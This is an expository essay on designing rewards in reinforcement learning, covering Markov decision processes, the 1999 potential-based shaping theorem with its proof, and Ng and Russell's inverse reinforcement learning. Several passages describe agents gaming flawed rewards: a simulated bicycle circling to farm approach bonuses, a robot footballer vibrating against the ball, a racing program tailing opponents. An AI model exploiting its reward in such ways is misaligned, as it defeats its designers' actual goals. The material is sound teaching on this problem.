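# Reward shaping, inverse reinforcement learning and preference elicitation as ways to design rewards in reinforcement learning

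## Reinforcement learning with a given reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot) learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Programs that play Go and programs that race simulated cars have been trained this way.

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that someone has already decided how much reward each event earns. Three lines of work address how to design that reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards that speed up learning, inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, and preference elicitation involves asking people questions about what they value. All three use mathematics from the standard theory.

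### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning tasks are usually described as Markov decision processes, which the field's usual textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), covers in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, a description of its situation, and picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. If a past event still affects those probabilities, the state must include a record of it.

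One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, on a low battery, drive home to recharge. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. A search that starts on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

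The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, the sum of rewards along a course of behaviour:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Tasks that reliably end, such as a game or a trip through a maze, don't need discounting, so γ can be set to 1.

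A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Two functions measure how good a policy is. V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and follows the policy from then on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher V in any state. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy. Some have several, but these all share the same value functions, written V* and Q*. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that at least one optimal policy is deterministic, so an agent can act optimally without choosing actions at random.

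The optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action there plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Each state has one such equation, so a task with n states gives n equations in n unknowns, and for a finite task with γ below 1 they have exactly one solution. Once V* is known, the agent can act optimally by looking one step ahead and taking an action that attains the maximum. With Q*, it can take the action with the highest Q*(s, a) without looking ahead or knowing the transition probabilities.

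### A delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries a parcel from a depot to a door. It receives a reward of 10 on arrival and a reward of −1 for each step. The short route has 3 steps and crosses a lawn, which adds a penalty of c. The long route keeps to the pavement and has 5 steps. Nothing is random and there is no discounting. The short route has a return of 10 − 3 − c = 7 − c and the long route has a return of 10 − 5 = 5, so the long route is best when c exceeds 2. At exactly 2, both routes are optimal.

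The Bellman equation gives the same result by working backwards from the door. One step from the door, the value is 9, because the last step subtracts 1 and adds 10. The value is 8 two steps away, 7 three steps away and 6 four steps away. If the robot meets the lawn on the first step of the short route, then Q*(depot, short) = −1 − c + 8 and Q*(depot, long) = −1 + 6, and V*(depot) is the larger of the two.

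The best route depends on every number in the set-up, including ones that seem unimportant, such as the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 5.39 − c and the long one about 2.47, so the robot should go round the lawn only if c exceeds about 2.92. If c = 2.5, the robot should cross the lawn, although it should go round if there were no discounting.

Adding a constant to all rewards can do more damage. In a task that never ends, it raises the value of every state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. In a task that ends, a case Sutton and Barto leave as an exercise, the best policy can change. Here, adding 2 to the reward for every step makes the returns 13 − c and 15, so the long route is better even with no penalty for crossing the lawn (c = 0). The robot now earns 1 for each step, so if it can take as many steps as it likes, it does best by never delivering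 the parcel.

### The reward as part of the problem statement

With a fixed reward, c is part of the problem statement, along with the map, and researchers study how to maximise the return that follows from c.

That is hard enough to fill a field. Solving the Bellman equation directly requires known transition probabilities and states that satisfy the Markov condition, as well as a great deal of computing. Backgammon meets the first two requirements, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto reckon that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Practical methods therefore approximate, and many of them learn from experience without knowing P. A common one, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action and revises it after each step:

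Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is a learning rate, for instance 0.1 (a different α from the can-collector's). The reward r is a number on the right-hand side, and the procedure is the same whatever rule produced that number. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) therefore describe rewards, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, as signals "whose source and meaning are irrelevant to RL theory and algorithms".

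A reward can be fixed in the sense that the agent cannot change it, or in the sense that the designer does not revise it. Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent, even when the circuit that computes it is inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The designer can still revise it as often as she likes. But researchers have tended to treat the reward as fixed in the second sense too. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a dissertation on reward design, describes the agent's reward in the typical framing as "a fixed, defined property of the problem". A year earlier, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) had complained in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that most research on autonomous agents studies how agents can achieve their goals "however they came to be defined".

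In *The Reward Problem*, a workshop paper from Google DeepMind, Mathewson (2024) separates "the RL Problem" of how to maximise a given reward efficiently from "the Reward Problem" of where the reward comes from and who designs it, and argues that the field has spent far too little effort on the second. The practical worry is that reinforcement learning will not get far outside the simulators built for it if people must write a new reward function for every new task and environment.

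A fixed external reward lets researchers compare many agents against one standard, as Mathewson grants. One could also defend taking the reward as given by pointing out that researchers who study image classifiers do not usually ask where the labels came from. Mathewson answers that people increasingly do ask. He also doubts that an algorithm tested only on rewards its own testers wrote can count as an algorithm for any reward. This second answer seems stronger. Results obtained with convenient rewards are weak evidence of how an algorithm will perform with inconvenient ones, although this does not show that anything is wrong with Q-learning or the Bellman equation.

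Even rewards that seem to follow directly from the rules of a game involve decisions. The program that mastered Go received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. But Go players do not fully agree on when a game is over and who has won, and Mathewson notes that computer Go relies on a particular rule set that makes the score computable.

Treating the reward as given reflects a broader idea that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis: all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This hypothesis holds only under certain conditions, and some simple tasks cannot be expressed with any reward of the usual kind. Even when a suitable reward exists, someone still has to find it.

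### What the designer wants and what the agent can learn

Late in their book, Sutton and Barto briefly discuss how to design rewards. They write that success depends on how well the reward "frames the goal of the application's designer" and on how well it "assesses progress in reaching that goal". These are separate demands, and taking the reward as given leaves open whether it meets either one.

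One question is what the designer wants. For the delivery robot, the designer must choose c, the number of extra steps an untrodden lawn is worth. For the can-collecting robot, the designer must choose the penalty for a rescue. The chapter sets it at three cans, which is fine for a textbook, but in a real office somebody would have to think about it. If the penalty were zero, searching until the battery dies would never be worse than driving home to recharge, because a rescue also ends with a full battery. The robot could then strand itself in the corridor repeatedly and still be acting optimally under its reward.

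Designers often do not know what a reward should include until they see the behaviour it produces. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car, where a first attempt might penalise crashes and reward reaching the destination. The designer also has to decide whether to penalise speeding or changing lanes too often. If the designer has not thought about the hard shoulder, the car may drive on it.

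The other question is which signal will make a limited agent learn what the designer wants. Suppose everyone agrees that c = 3, and a Q-learning robot starts with all its estimates at zero and takes the long route. On its first trip, the arrival bonus changes only the estimate for the last step before the door. On the second trip, it also changes the estimate for the step before that. The bonus first affects the estimate at the depot on the fifth trip, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the change is very small. This route has only five steps. In a task with thousands of steps between rewards, an agent that begins by acting at random may never reach the goal. Sutton and Barto call this the problem of sparse reward.

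OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 gives some idea of the size of the effect. Its designers rewarded it for a weighted mixture of events that they thought led towards winning. In an experiment that Mathewson recounts, they also trained an agent on wins and losses alone. That agent still learned, but about ten times more slowly, and it stalled for a while midway. A tenfold difference in training time can decide whether a project gets finished, though this is only one comparison in one game.

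The obvious remedy is to reward progress toward the goal, but the sources disagree about it. Sorg suggests that a chess program might learn better if it were also rewarded for taking the opponent's queen. Sutton and Barto warn, with nearly the same example, that a program rewarded for captures may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Lecture slides by Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give illustrative rewards of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a queen, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.1 for a pawn. With these rewards, a draw in which the program takes a queen, two bishops and eight pawns yields 1.7, while a quick checkmate without captures yields 1. Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward unchanged and give the agent a rough initial guess at the value function. Sorg's dissertation instead treats the designer's goal and the agent's reward as two different functions, a distinction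 that Singh and others introduced in 2009.

In practice the two questions are hard to separate. Mathewson describes how engineers at Sony trained a program to race against champions of the driving game Gran Turismo. They first rewarded it for progress around the track. When an opponent was fast enough, the program learned to follow close behind, which earned the progress reward without risking a collision. The engineers then added a reward for overtaking. One could describe the first reward as misstating the goal, which was to win, or as a reasonable but incomplete training signal for a goal everyone knew. The engineers did not need to decide between these descriptions. They watched the cars and adjusted the rewards, and Sutton and Barto report that most reward design proceeds by this sort of informal trial and error.

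Each of the three approaches replaces this with something more systematic. Reward shaping takes c as known and adds further rewards, such as one for each step nearer the door, to make the better route easier for a limited agent to find. Inverse reinforcement learning and preference elicitation are ways to find out what the designer wants. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the former as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". For example, a courier who always walks round the lawn is evidence that c is at least 2. Preference elicitation involves asking the lawn's owner how long a delay she would accept to keep the robot off the grass.

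## Reward shaping and the theorem of 1999

A delivery robot that earns its only positive reward at the door learns slowly, because information about that reward moves back only one step per trip. A shaping reward F can speed up learning by rewarding the robot along the way. The designer trains the robot on R + F, where R is the objective reward, but still judges it by R alone.

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. An experimenter who wants an animal to press a lever can wait for it to do so by accident, but the animal learns faster if the experimenter starts by feeding it whenever it approaches the lever. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) presents shaping with rewards as the natural extension of this practice to machines. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a lecture at Brown University, uses the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers from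 a closet. The trainer first rewards the dog for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Parr doubts that anyone wants to keep adjusting rewards like this for a robot, though it may be satisfying with a pet. Most reward shaping in reinforcement learning has therefore used a rule the designer writes before training starts.

Roboticists took up the idea in the early 1990s. Laud recounts that Dorigo and Colombetti used it in 1993 to turn a trainer's suggestions into a control strategy for a small mobile robot, and that in 1994 Matarić trained several robots to forage by rewarding them for estimated progress and for reaching more than one kind of goal. These projects had some success, but nobody had a rule for telling a helpful bonus from a harmful one.

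### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example of a harmful bonus comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing while it headed back. Randløv and Alstrøm remarked that their reward function rewarded this behaviour. According to Laud, they then tuned the function by hand until it balanced staying upright and steering for the goal tolerably well.

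In Parr's version of the story, the bonus is for balancing, and it outweighs the reward for arriving. Such a bonus could also produce circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall. But Klassen (2016) quotes a passage from the 1998 paper in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and it clearly attributes the circles to the bonus for approaching the goal. Parr's other example is a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball. The robot stands beside the ball and "vibrates" against it, and never tries to score.

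In the delivery robot example, suppose there is no discounting and the designer adds a reward of 3 for every step towards the door, with no extra penalty for stepping back. The original penalty of 1 per step still applies, so a forward step now earns 2 and a backward step loses 1. By stepping forward and back, the robot returns to where it started and gains 1, and it can repeat this for ever. Delivering the parcel by the long route earns 20 in all (the original 5 plus five bonuses of 3), so a robot that steps forward and back 21 times collects more reward than one that delivers.

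Discounting can hide the fault. If γ is below about 0.96, the reward of 10 for arriving now is worth more than an endless series of small gains, so the robot delivers. A designer who tested the bonus at γ = 0.9 would see nothing wrong with it.

The bonus would also distort the choice of route for a robot that could not turn back. The short route collects three bonuses and the long route five, so their returns are 16 − c and 20. The robot would go round the lawn even if nobody minded it walking across (c = 0).

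### One number for each state

Charging 3 for every backward step would stop the pacing, but it would leave the long route with two bonuses too many. To cure both faults at once, the designer can give each state a single number and pay the agent for the change in that number. This is the proposal of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The number is the potential Φ(s), and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

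F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that a shaping reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever function the designer picks for Φ. This property is called policy invariance. Researchers already knew from utility theory that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also preserves the optimal policies, but potential-based shaping is far more useful to someone who wants to give an agent hints.

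For the delivery robot, a natural choice of Φ(s) is minus the fewest steps needed to reach the door from s. The short route takes three steps, so Φ is −3 at the depot and 0 at the door. With γ = 1, each step along the short route raises the potential by 1, so shaping adds 3 to that route's return. The first step of the long route leads to a square four steps from the door, which lowers the potential from −3 to −4 and subtracts 1 from the return. The four remaining steps each add 1, so the long route also gains 3. The returns rise from 7 − c and 5 to 10 − c and 8. The difference between them is still 2 − c, so the robot should still go round the lawn exactly when c exceeds 2.

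This works because the potentials of all the states in between cancel. Along any course of behaviour s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent goes on forever, Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent gets that amount whatever it does, so it doesn't affect which actions are best.

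People often sum this up by saying that an agent gains nothing from a loop. That is exactly right at γ = 1, since a loop ends at the potential where it began. With discounting, the claim needs the more careful wording in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), which is that no policy can raise its total shaped return by looping. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot is three steps from the door. Stepping forward and back earns it 0.57 in shaping rewards. Walking straight to the door would have earned it 3, but after the loop that 3 comes two steps later and is worth only 2.43. The two amounts add up to 3, so the robot has taken two extra steps without increasing its total shaping reward.

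Parr mentions that people sometimes leave out the γ in the formula. In the delivery task with γ = 0.9, the robot should go round the lawn once c exceeds about 2.92. If the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the threshold rises to about 3.54, so a robot with c set at 3.2 will cross the lawn when it should go round.

### The proof

The cancelling sum already makes the result plausible. The proof that Klassen presents goes through the Bellman equation instead, and it yields a formula for the new values as well. It starts from the equation for the optimal values of the original task:

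Q*(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)] − Φ(s)

On the right, Φ(s) can move inside the square brackets, because the probabilities add up to 1 and averaging a constant leaves it as it was. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can go inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′:

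Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The two middle terms are the shaping reward F. The expression Q* − Φ now appears on both sides, and writing Q′ for it gives

Q′(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q′(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the task with reward R + F. For γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q′ must be the optimal value function of the shaped task:

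Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

To act optimally in state s, an agent compares the values of the actions available there. Shaping lowers all of them by the same Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same and so does the best one. Every policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R, and the reverse holds too. (For anyone trying to infer a reward from behaviour this is bad news, since optimal behaviour gives no clue to Φ.)

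Klassen adds that the same subtraction holds for every policy. Shaping therefore does not change how far a policy falls short of the best one in any state. This matters in practice because learning usually stops at a policy that is only nearly optimal. If that policy falls short by 0.5 in the shaped task, it also falls short by 0.5 in the real one.

### Tasks that end

When γ = 1, the last step of the proof fails as it stands, because the Bellman equation may have many solutions. In an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it earns no further reward, the equation is V = 0 + V, which any number satisfies. Klassen's slides give the two extra assumptions for this case: an absorbing state exists, and every policy eventually reaches it with probability 1. The absorbing state then has value 0 by definition, which determines the values of all the other states.

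The shaped task ends in the same absorbing state, where its value is also 0. So the formula Q′ = Q* − Φ can hold there only if the state's potential is 0. This doesn't restrict the designer when there is only one absorbing state. At γ = 1 the shaping reward depends only on differences between potentials, so she can subtract that state's potential from all of them without changing the reward.

The delivery robot violates the second assumption, since it can pace up and down and never arrive. The violation does no harm in this task, because every step has a reward of −1 and the sum of the shaping rewards stays bounded, so pacing forever has a return of minus infinity with or without shaping.

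When a task can end in several states, shaping can favour one ending over another. If the robot can finish at the front door or the back door, and the front door's potential is 5 higher, then at γ = 1 shaping adds 5 more to the return for finishing at the front than at the back. Bahrpeyma gives the standard remedy, which is to set the potential to zero in every state where the task ends.

The theorem also explains why adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends but can be ruinous in one that does. With γ below 1, a constant k per step is the shaping reward produced by a flat potential, Φ = −k/(1 − γ) everywhere. With γ = 1, a flat potential produces a shaping reward of zero, and no potential can produce an extra 2 for every step, the bonus that tipped the robot towards the long route.

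### What happens with any other bonus

According to the second half of the theorem, if no function Φ satisfies F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every transition, then there are some transition probabilities and some objective reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing features for classifiers, restates the theorem in an appendix and includes two qualifications for γ = 1: the formula need not hold for transitions out of the absorbing state, and the transition probabilities must always lead to that state eventually.

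A small example with γ = 1 shows how a shaping reward F that isn't potential-based can change the optimal policy. If F were potential-based and the end of the task had potential 0, the potential of any other state would have to be minus the bonus for stepping from there straight to the end. In the simplest case where this fails, going from a state u to the end through another state v collects a different total bonus from going there directly. Suppose the detour collects 1 more, these are the only two routes from u, and the direct route is better by ½ under R. Then the agent should go straight to the end under R, but it takes the detour under R + F.

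For every bonus that is not potential-based, there is some task that it spoils, but the designer may never meet that task. Suppose she gives the delivery robot a bonus of 0.1 for each step towards the door and no penalty for stepping back, which is not potential-based. Pacing now has a net reward of −1.9 per loop, and the value of c at which the two routes tie moves only from 2 to 1.8. If the lawn's owner has set c at 3, the robot still goes round the lawn, as it should. Bahrpeyma accordingly states the necessity half of the theorem as the claim that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe for all transition dynamics.

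On a harder task, Laud trained a simulated two-legged walker with a shaping reward that was not potential-based. After 10,000 training episodes it covered more than 10 metres on average, against less than 8 metres for a walker without shaping. Parr says in his lecture that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping", but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, observes that most successes in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses with no guarantee of policy invariance. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the second is more specific. It is also what one would expect if roboticists test their bonuses directly on their robots. The guarantee is most useful to a designer who does not know the dynamics and cannot easily check what the agent has learned.

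### The ideal potential

Since every potential is safe, the designer can look for one that makes learning easy. The formula Q′ = Q* − Φ points to Φ(s) = V*(s) as the best candidate. With this potential, the value of every state in the shaped task is V*(s) − V*(s) = 0, so the best action in each state has value 0 and every worse action has a negative value. Many agents start with all their estimates at zero, and such an agent already has the correct values for the best actions. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) quotes a remark by Ng and colleagues that the agent would then have only the non-zero Q-values left to learn.

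For the delivery robot with c = 3 and no discounting, V* is 5 at the depot and then 6, 7, 8 and 9 along the pavement. With V* as the potential, the first step onto the pavement has a shaped reward of −1 + 1 = 0, as do the next three steps. The last step has a reward of −1 + 10 = 9 and lowers the potential from 9 to 0, so its shaped reward is also 0. The first step onto the lawn has a reward of −4 and raises the potential from 5 to 8, so its shaped reward is −4 + 3 = −1. This matches the difference in return between the short route, which has a return of 4, and the long one, which has a return of 5. The difference therefore appears in the reward for a single step, whereas without shaping the robot has to complete both trips several times before its estimates reflect it.

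Laud calls the gain in V* from one state to the next the "opportunity value" of an action, and recommends it as a model for all shaping rewards because adding it to the ordinary reward is enough to identify the best action at once. He concedes that a designer who knew V* would have no need to train anything. But she can often guess at it. Parr's example is a cart that must balance a pole. If the only reward is a penalty for letting the pole fall, all other positions look alike to the agent until the effect of the penalty has worked its way back to them. If the potential is minus the angle between the pole and the vertical, the agent soon learns that tipping is bad. This potential is a crude estimate of V*, but it puts the positions in roughly the right order.

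### The experiments of 1999

Ng and colleagues tested rough guesses of this kind in two simulated worlds. In the first, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. It can try to move north, south, east or west, which succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise it moves in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The theorem requires that every policy eventually reach the goal in this case, and the random moves ensure that it does.

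To guess V*, they reasoned that an agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step. The number of steps still to come is then about the distance to the goal, counted along rows and columns, divided by 0.8:

Φ₀(s) = −distance(s, goal) / 0.8

This is a very good guess. A move of one square towards the goal raises Φ₀ by 1.25. In the interior of the grid, the random moves are as likely to help as to hurt, so an attempt to move closer raises Φ₀ by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 on average. This cancels the reward of −1 for the step, so the average shaped reward for trying to move closer is zero, as it would be with V*. The experiments compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀, and with ½Φ₀, which has the right shape but half the right size.

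The second world was a grid with numbered flags. The agent had to pick up flags 1 to 4 in order and then go to the goal, and the state included a record of the flags it already had, as the Markov condition requires. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, since the next flag may lie the other way. The first potential therefore ignored position and counted flags:

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

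Here n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The formula divides the journey into five equal legs and counts the agent as always halfway through the current one. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag. In effect, the agent receives a bonus of 0.2t for every flag, plus 0.1t at the goal, and nothing for its movements in between. Many designers would have chosen similar bonuses without any theory. They are safe here because the agent cannot put a flag back and collect it again, and if it could, putting the flag back would subtract the bonus. A second potential, Φ₁, used a more finely tuned estimate of the remaining steps.

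The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials based on distances and on subgoals can bring "substantial reductions in learning time". This is good evidence that a reasonable guess at V* can help, but weaker evidence about tasks that people find hard to specify or solve. Both test environments were small grids, and the experimenters knew the rules well enough to write down something close to V*.

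*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem describes where learning should end up but not how fast it gets there, so a bad potential can slow learning without limit. If the designer of the delivery robot gives a high potential to the yard behind the depot, the robot earns a large reward for entering the yard and loses it all on leaving. The best policy is still to deliver the parcel, but a robot that has just begun to learn may spend a long time in the yard. Parr considers the damage limited because the optimal policy stays the same, which is true for an agent that can train for as long as it needs. Laud criticises the 1999 paper for largely not analysing which shaping rewards speed up learning and which slow it down. Wiewiora (2003) gave part of an answer in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proving that for Q-learning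 a potential has the same effect as a set of initial estimates.

### What the designer must already know

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy for R unchanged, whatever R is. Suppose the lawn's owner would accept a delay of four steps to keep the robot off the grass, but the designer has set c at 1. A well-chosen potential will then help the robot learn faster to cross the lawn. The proof doesn't depend on where R came from. It requires only a reward that somebody has already declared to be the real one, and a separate F added to help the agent learn.

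Reward shaping takes the objective reward as known and leaves only the guidance open to design. Randløv and Alstrøm knew that they wanted the bicycle to reach the goal, and their mistake was entirely in the rewards they added as guidance. It is less clear that the engineers who taught a program to race in Gran Turismo knew their objective reward, since they never had to say which of their rewards expressed the aim and which were only guidance. Without that distinction, there is no original set of optimal policies for shaping to preserve.

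## Inverse reinforcement learning as stated in 2000

Reward shaping needs an objective reward that somebody has already written down. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which is to work out, from a record of how an agent acts, which reward function it is maximising. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward function and learning how to act.

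One motive was to explain the behaviour of animals and people. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to model how bees forage and how songbirds learn to sing, two examples that lecture slides from McGill University (2024) credit to Ng and Russell's introduction. Such a model needs a reward function, which researchers cannot observe directly. A bee may weigh nectar against the length of the flight and the danger from predators, and a biologist cannot know the weights in advance.

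The other motive was to teach a machine a task that an expert can do but cannot easily describe. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, another lecture at Brown, Parr (2024) asks what a person is optimising when she rides a bicycle. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a busy motorway. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but it must also keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. She then has to choose how to balance these aims, and recordings of real drivers already show how people do it.

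A machine could instead copy the expert's actions. Parr considers this simple but fragile, because the machine learns what to do only in the situations that the expert met. A reward function carries over more easily to new situations. Suppose roadworks lengthen the delivery robot's pavement route from 5 steps to 8. A robot that copies the old route still goes round the lawn, while a robot that has the lawn penalty c can recompute the best route. Ng and Russell wrote that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task (quoted in Sokolov, 2018).

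Control theorists had already studied a similar problem, called inverse optimal control, and economists had long inferred people's preferences from what they buy. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the version for Markov decision processes.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

They began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ (below 1) and the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states she never visits. The number of states is finite, and the reward R(s) depends only on the state. The observer renumbers the actions in each state so that the expert's choice is always a₁. In a grid, for example, a₁ may mean north in one square and east in the next.

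Write R and V as columns with one number for each state. Let P₁ be a square table whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next state after a₁, and let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a. The expert's values are the immediate rewards plus the discounted values of the next states:

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged. By the Bellman equation, the policy is optimal exactly when no other action a beats a₁ in any state, if the agent returns to the expert's policy afterwards:

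R + γP₁V ≥ R + γPₐV

The reward for the current state is the same on both sides, so it cancels, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides. This leaves P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

The left side is a column with one component for each state, and every component must be at least zero.

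The expression is easiest to read from right to left. R lists the unknown rewards. The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, and its entry for states s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted. Multiplying it by R gives the expected return from each state. Multiplying the result by P₁ − Pₐ gives the average return over the states that action a₁ may lead to, minus the average over the states that action a may lead to.

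Suppose a courier chooses at each step whether to stand next on the pavement or the lawn, and always chooses the pavement. A step on the pavement has reward p, a step on the lawn has reward g, and γ = 0.9. If she starts on the pavement, she makes 10 discounted visits to it and none to the lawn, so V(pavement) = 10p. If she starts on the lawn, she makes 1 discounted visit to it and 9 to the pavement, so V(lawn) = 9p + g. From either place, her action leads to the pavement and the alternative leads to the lawn, so both components of the condition are 10p − (9p + g) = p − g. Her behaviour is optimal exactly when p is at least as large as g.

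In general, the condition is a list of linear inequalities, because the rewards R are the only unknowns and are never multiplied together. A task with n states and k actions has n(k − 1) inequalities, so a grid of 25 squares with four actions has 75 inequalities in 25 unknown rewards.

### Too many answers

A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the condition, because every policy, including the expert's, then has a return of zero and is optimal. A reward of 5 in every state also satisfies it, because each row of P₁ and of Pₐ adds up to 1, so multiplying their difference by a column of equal numbers gives zero.

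This is consistent with the delivery task, where adding 2 to the reward for every step changed the best route. In the matrix version, a task ends in a state that the agent can never leave, and a constant reward must also apply in that state. A robot that arrives early therefore keeps receiving the constant at the door and gains nothing by taking longer.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and Arora and Doshi credit them with noticing it first. The problem isn't limited to constant rewards. If a reward satisfies the condition, so does 10 times that reward, and so does the sum of any two rewards that satisfy it. With p = 1, the courier's choices are equally compatible with g = 0.99 and g = −1000. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of methods that infer objectives from decisions, points out that potential-based shaping yields infinitely many more compatible rewards when the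 reward may depend on the next state.

Watching the expert for longer does not help, because in this case the observer already knows the whole policy. (Later theorems describe how much of the reward different kinds of data can determine.)

### Choosing one reward

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those that make the expert's action clearly better than the next-best one. They also preferred small rewards, ideally zero in most states. Together these preferences give an optimisation problem:

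maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

The minimum runs over the actions other than a₁, so the first sum adds up a₁'s margin over the next-best action in each state. The second sum is an L1 penalty, whose weight λ the designer sets. It tends to push many rewards to exactly zero. The solution must satisfy the optimality condition, and no reward may exceed Rmax in absolute value. Without this bound, doubling all the rewards would double the expression, so a positive value could grow without limit.

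With a few extra variables, this becomes a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints), which computers can solve quickly and reliably. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) recommends the formulation to neuroscientists for that reason. Most later IRL methods search for a local optimum and may return different answers on different runs, which makes it harder for a laboratory to base further experiments on the result.

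For the courier, the expression is 2(p − g) − λ(|p| + |g|). If λ is below 2, the solution is p = 1 and g = −1 when Rmax is 1, and p = 100 and g = −100 when Rmax is 100. The courier's behaviour determines which reward is larger, but their size comes from the bound the designer chose. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards are zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem of this form has such a threshold. They suggest searching for a λ just below the threshold, which gives about the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

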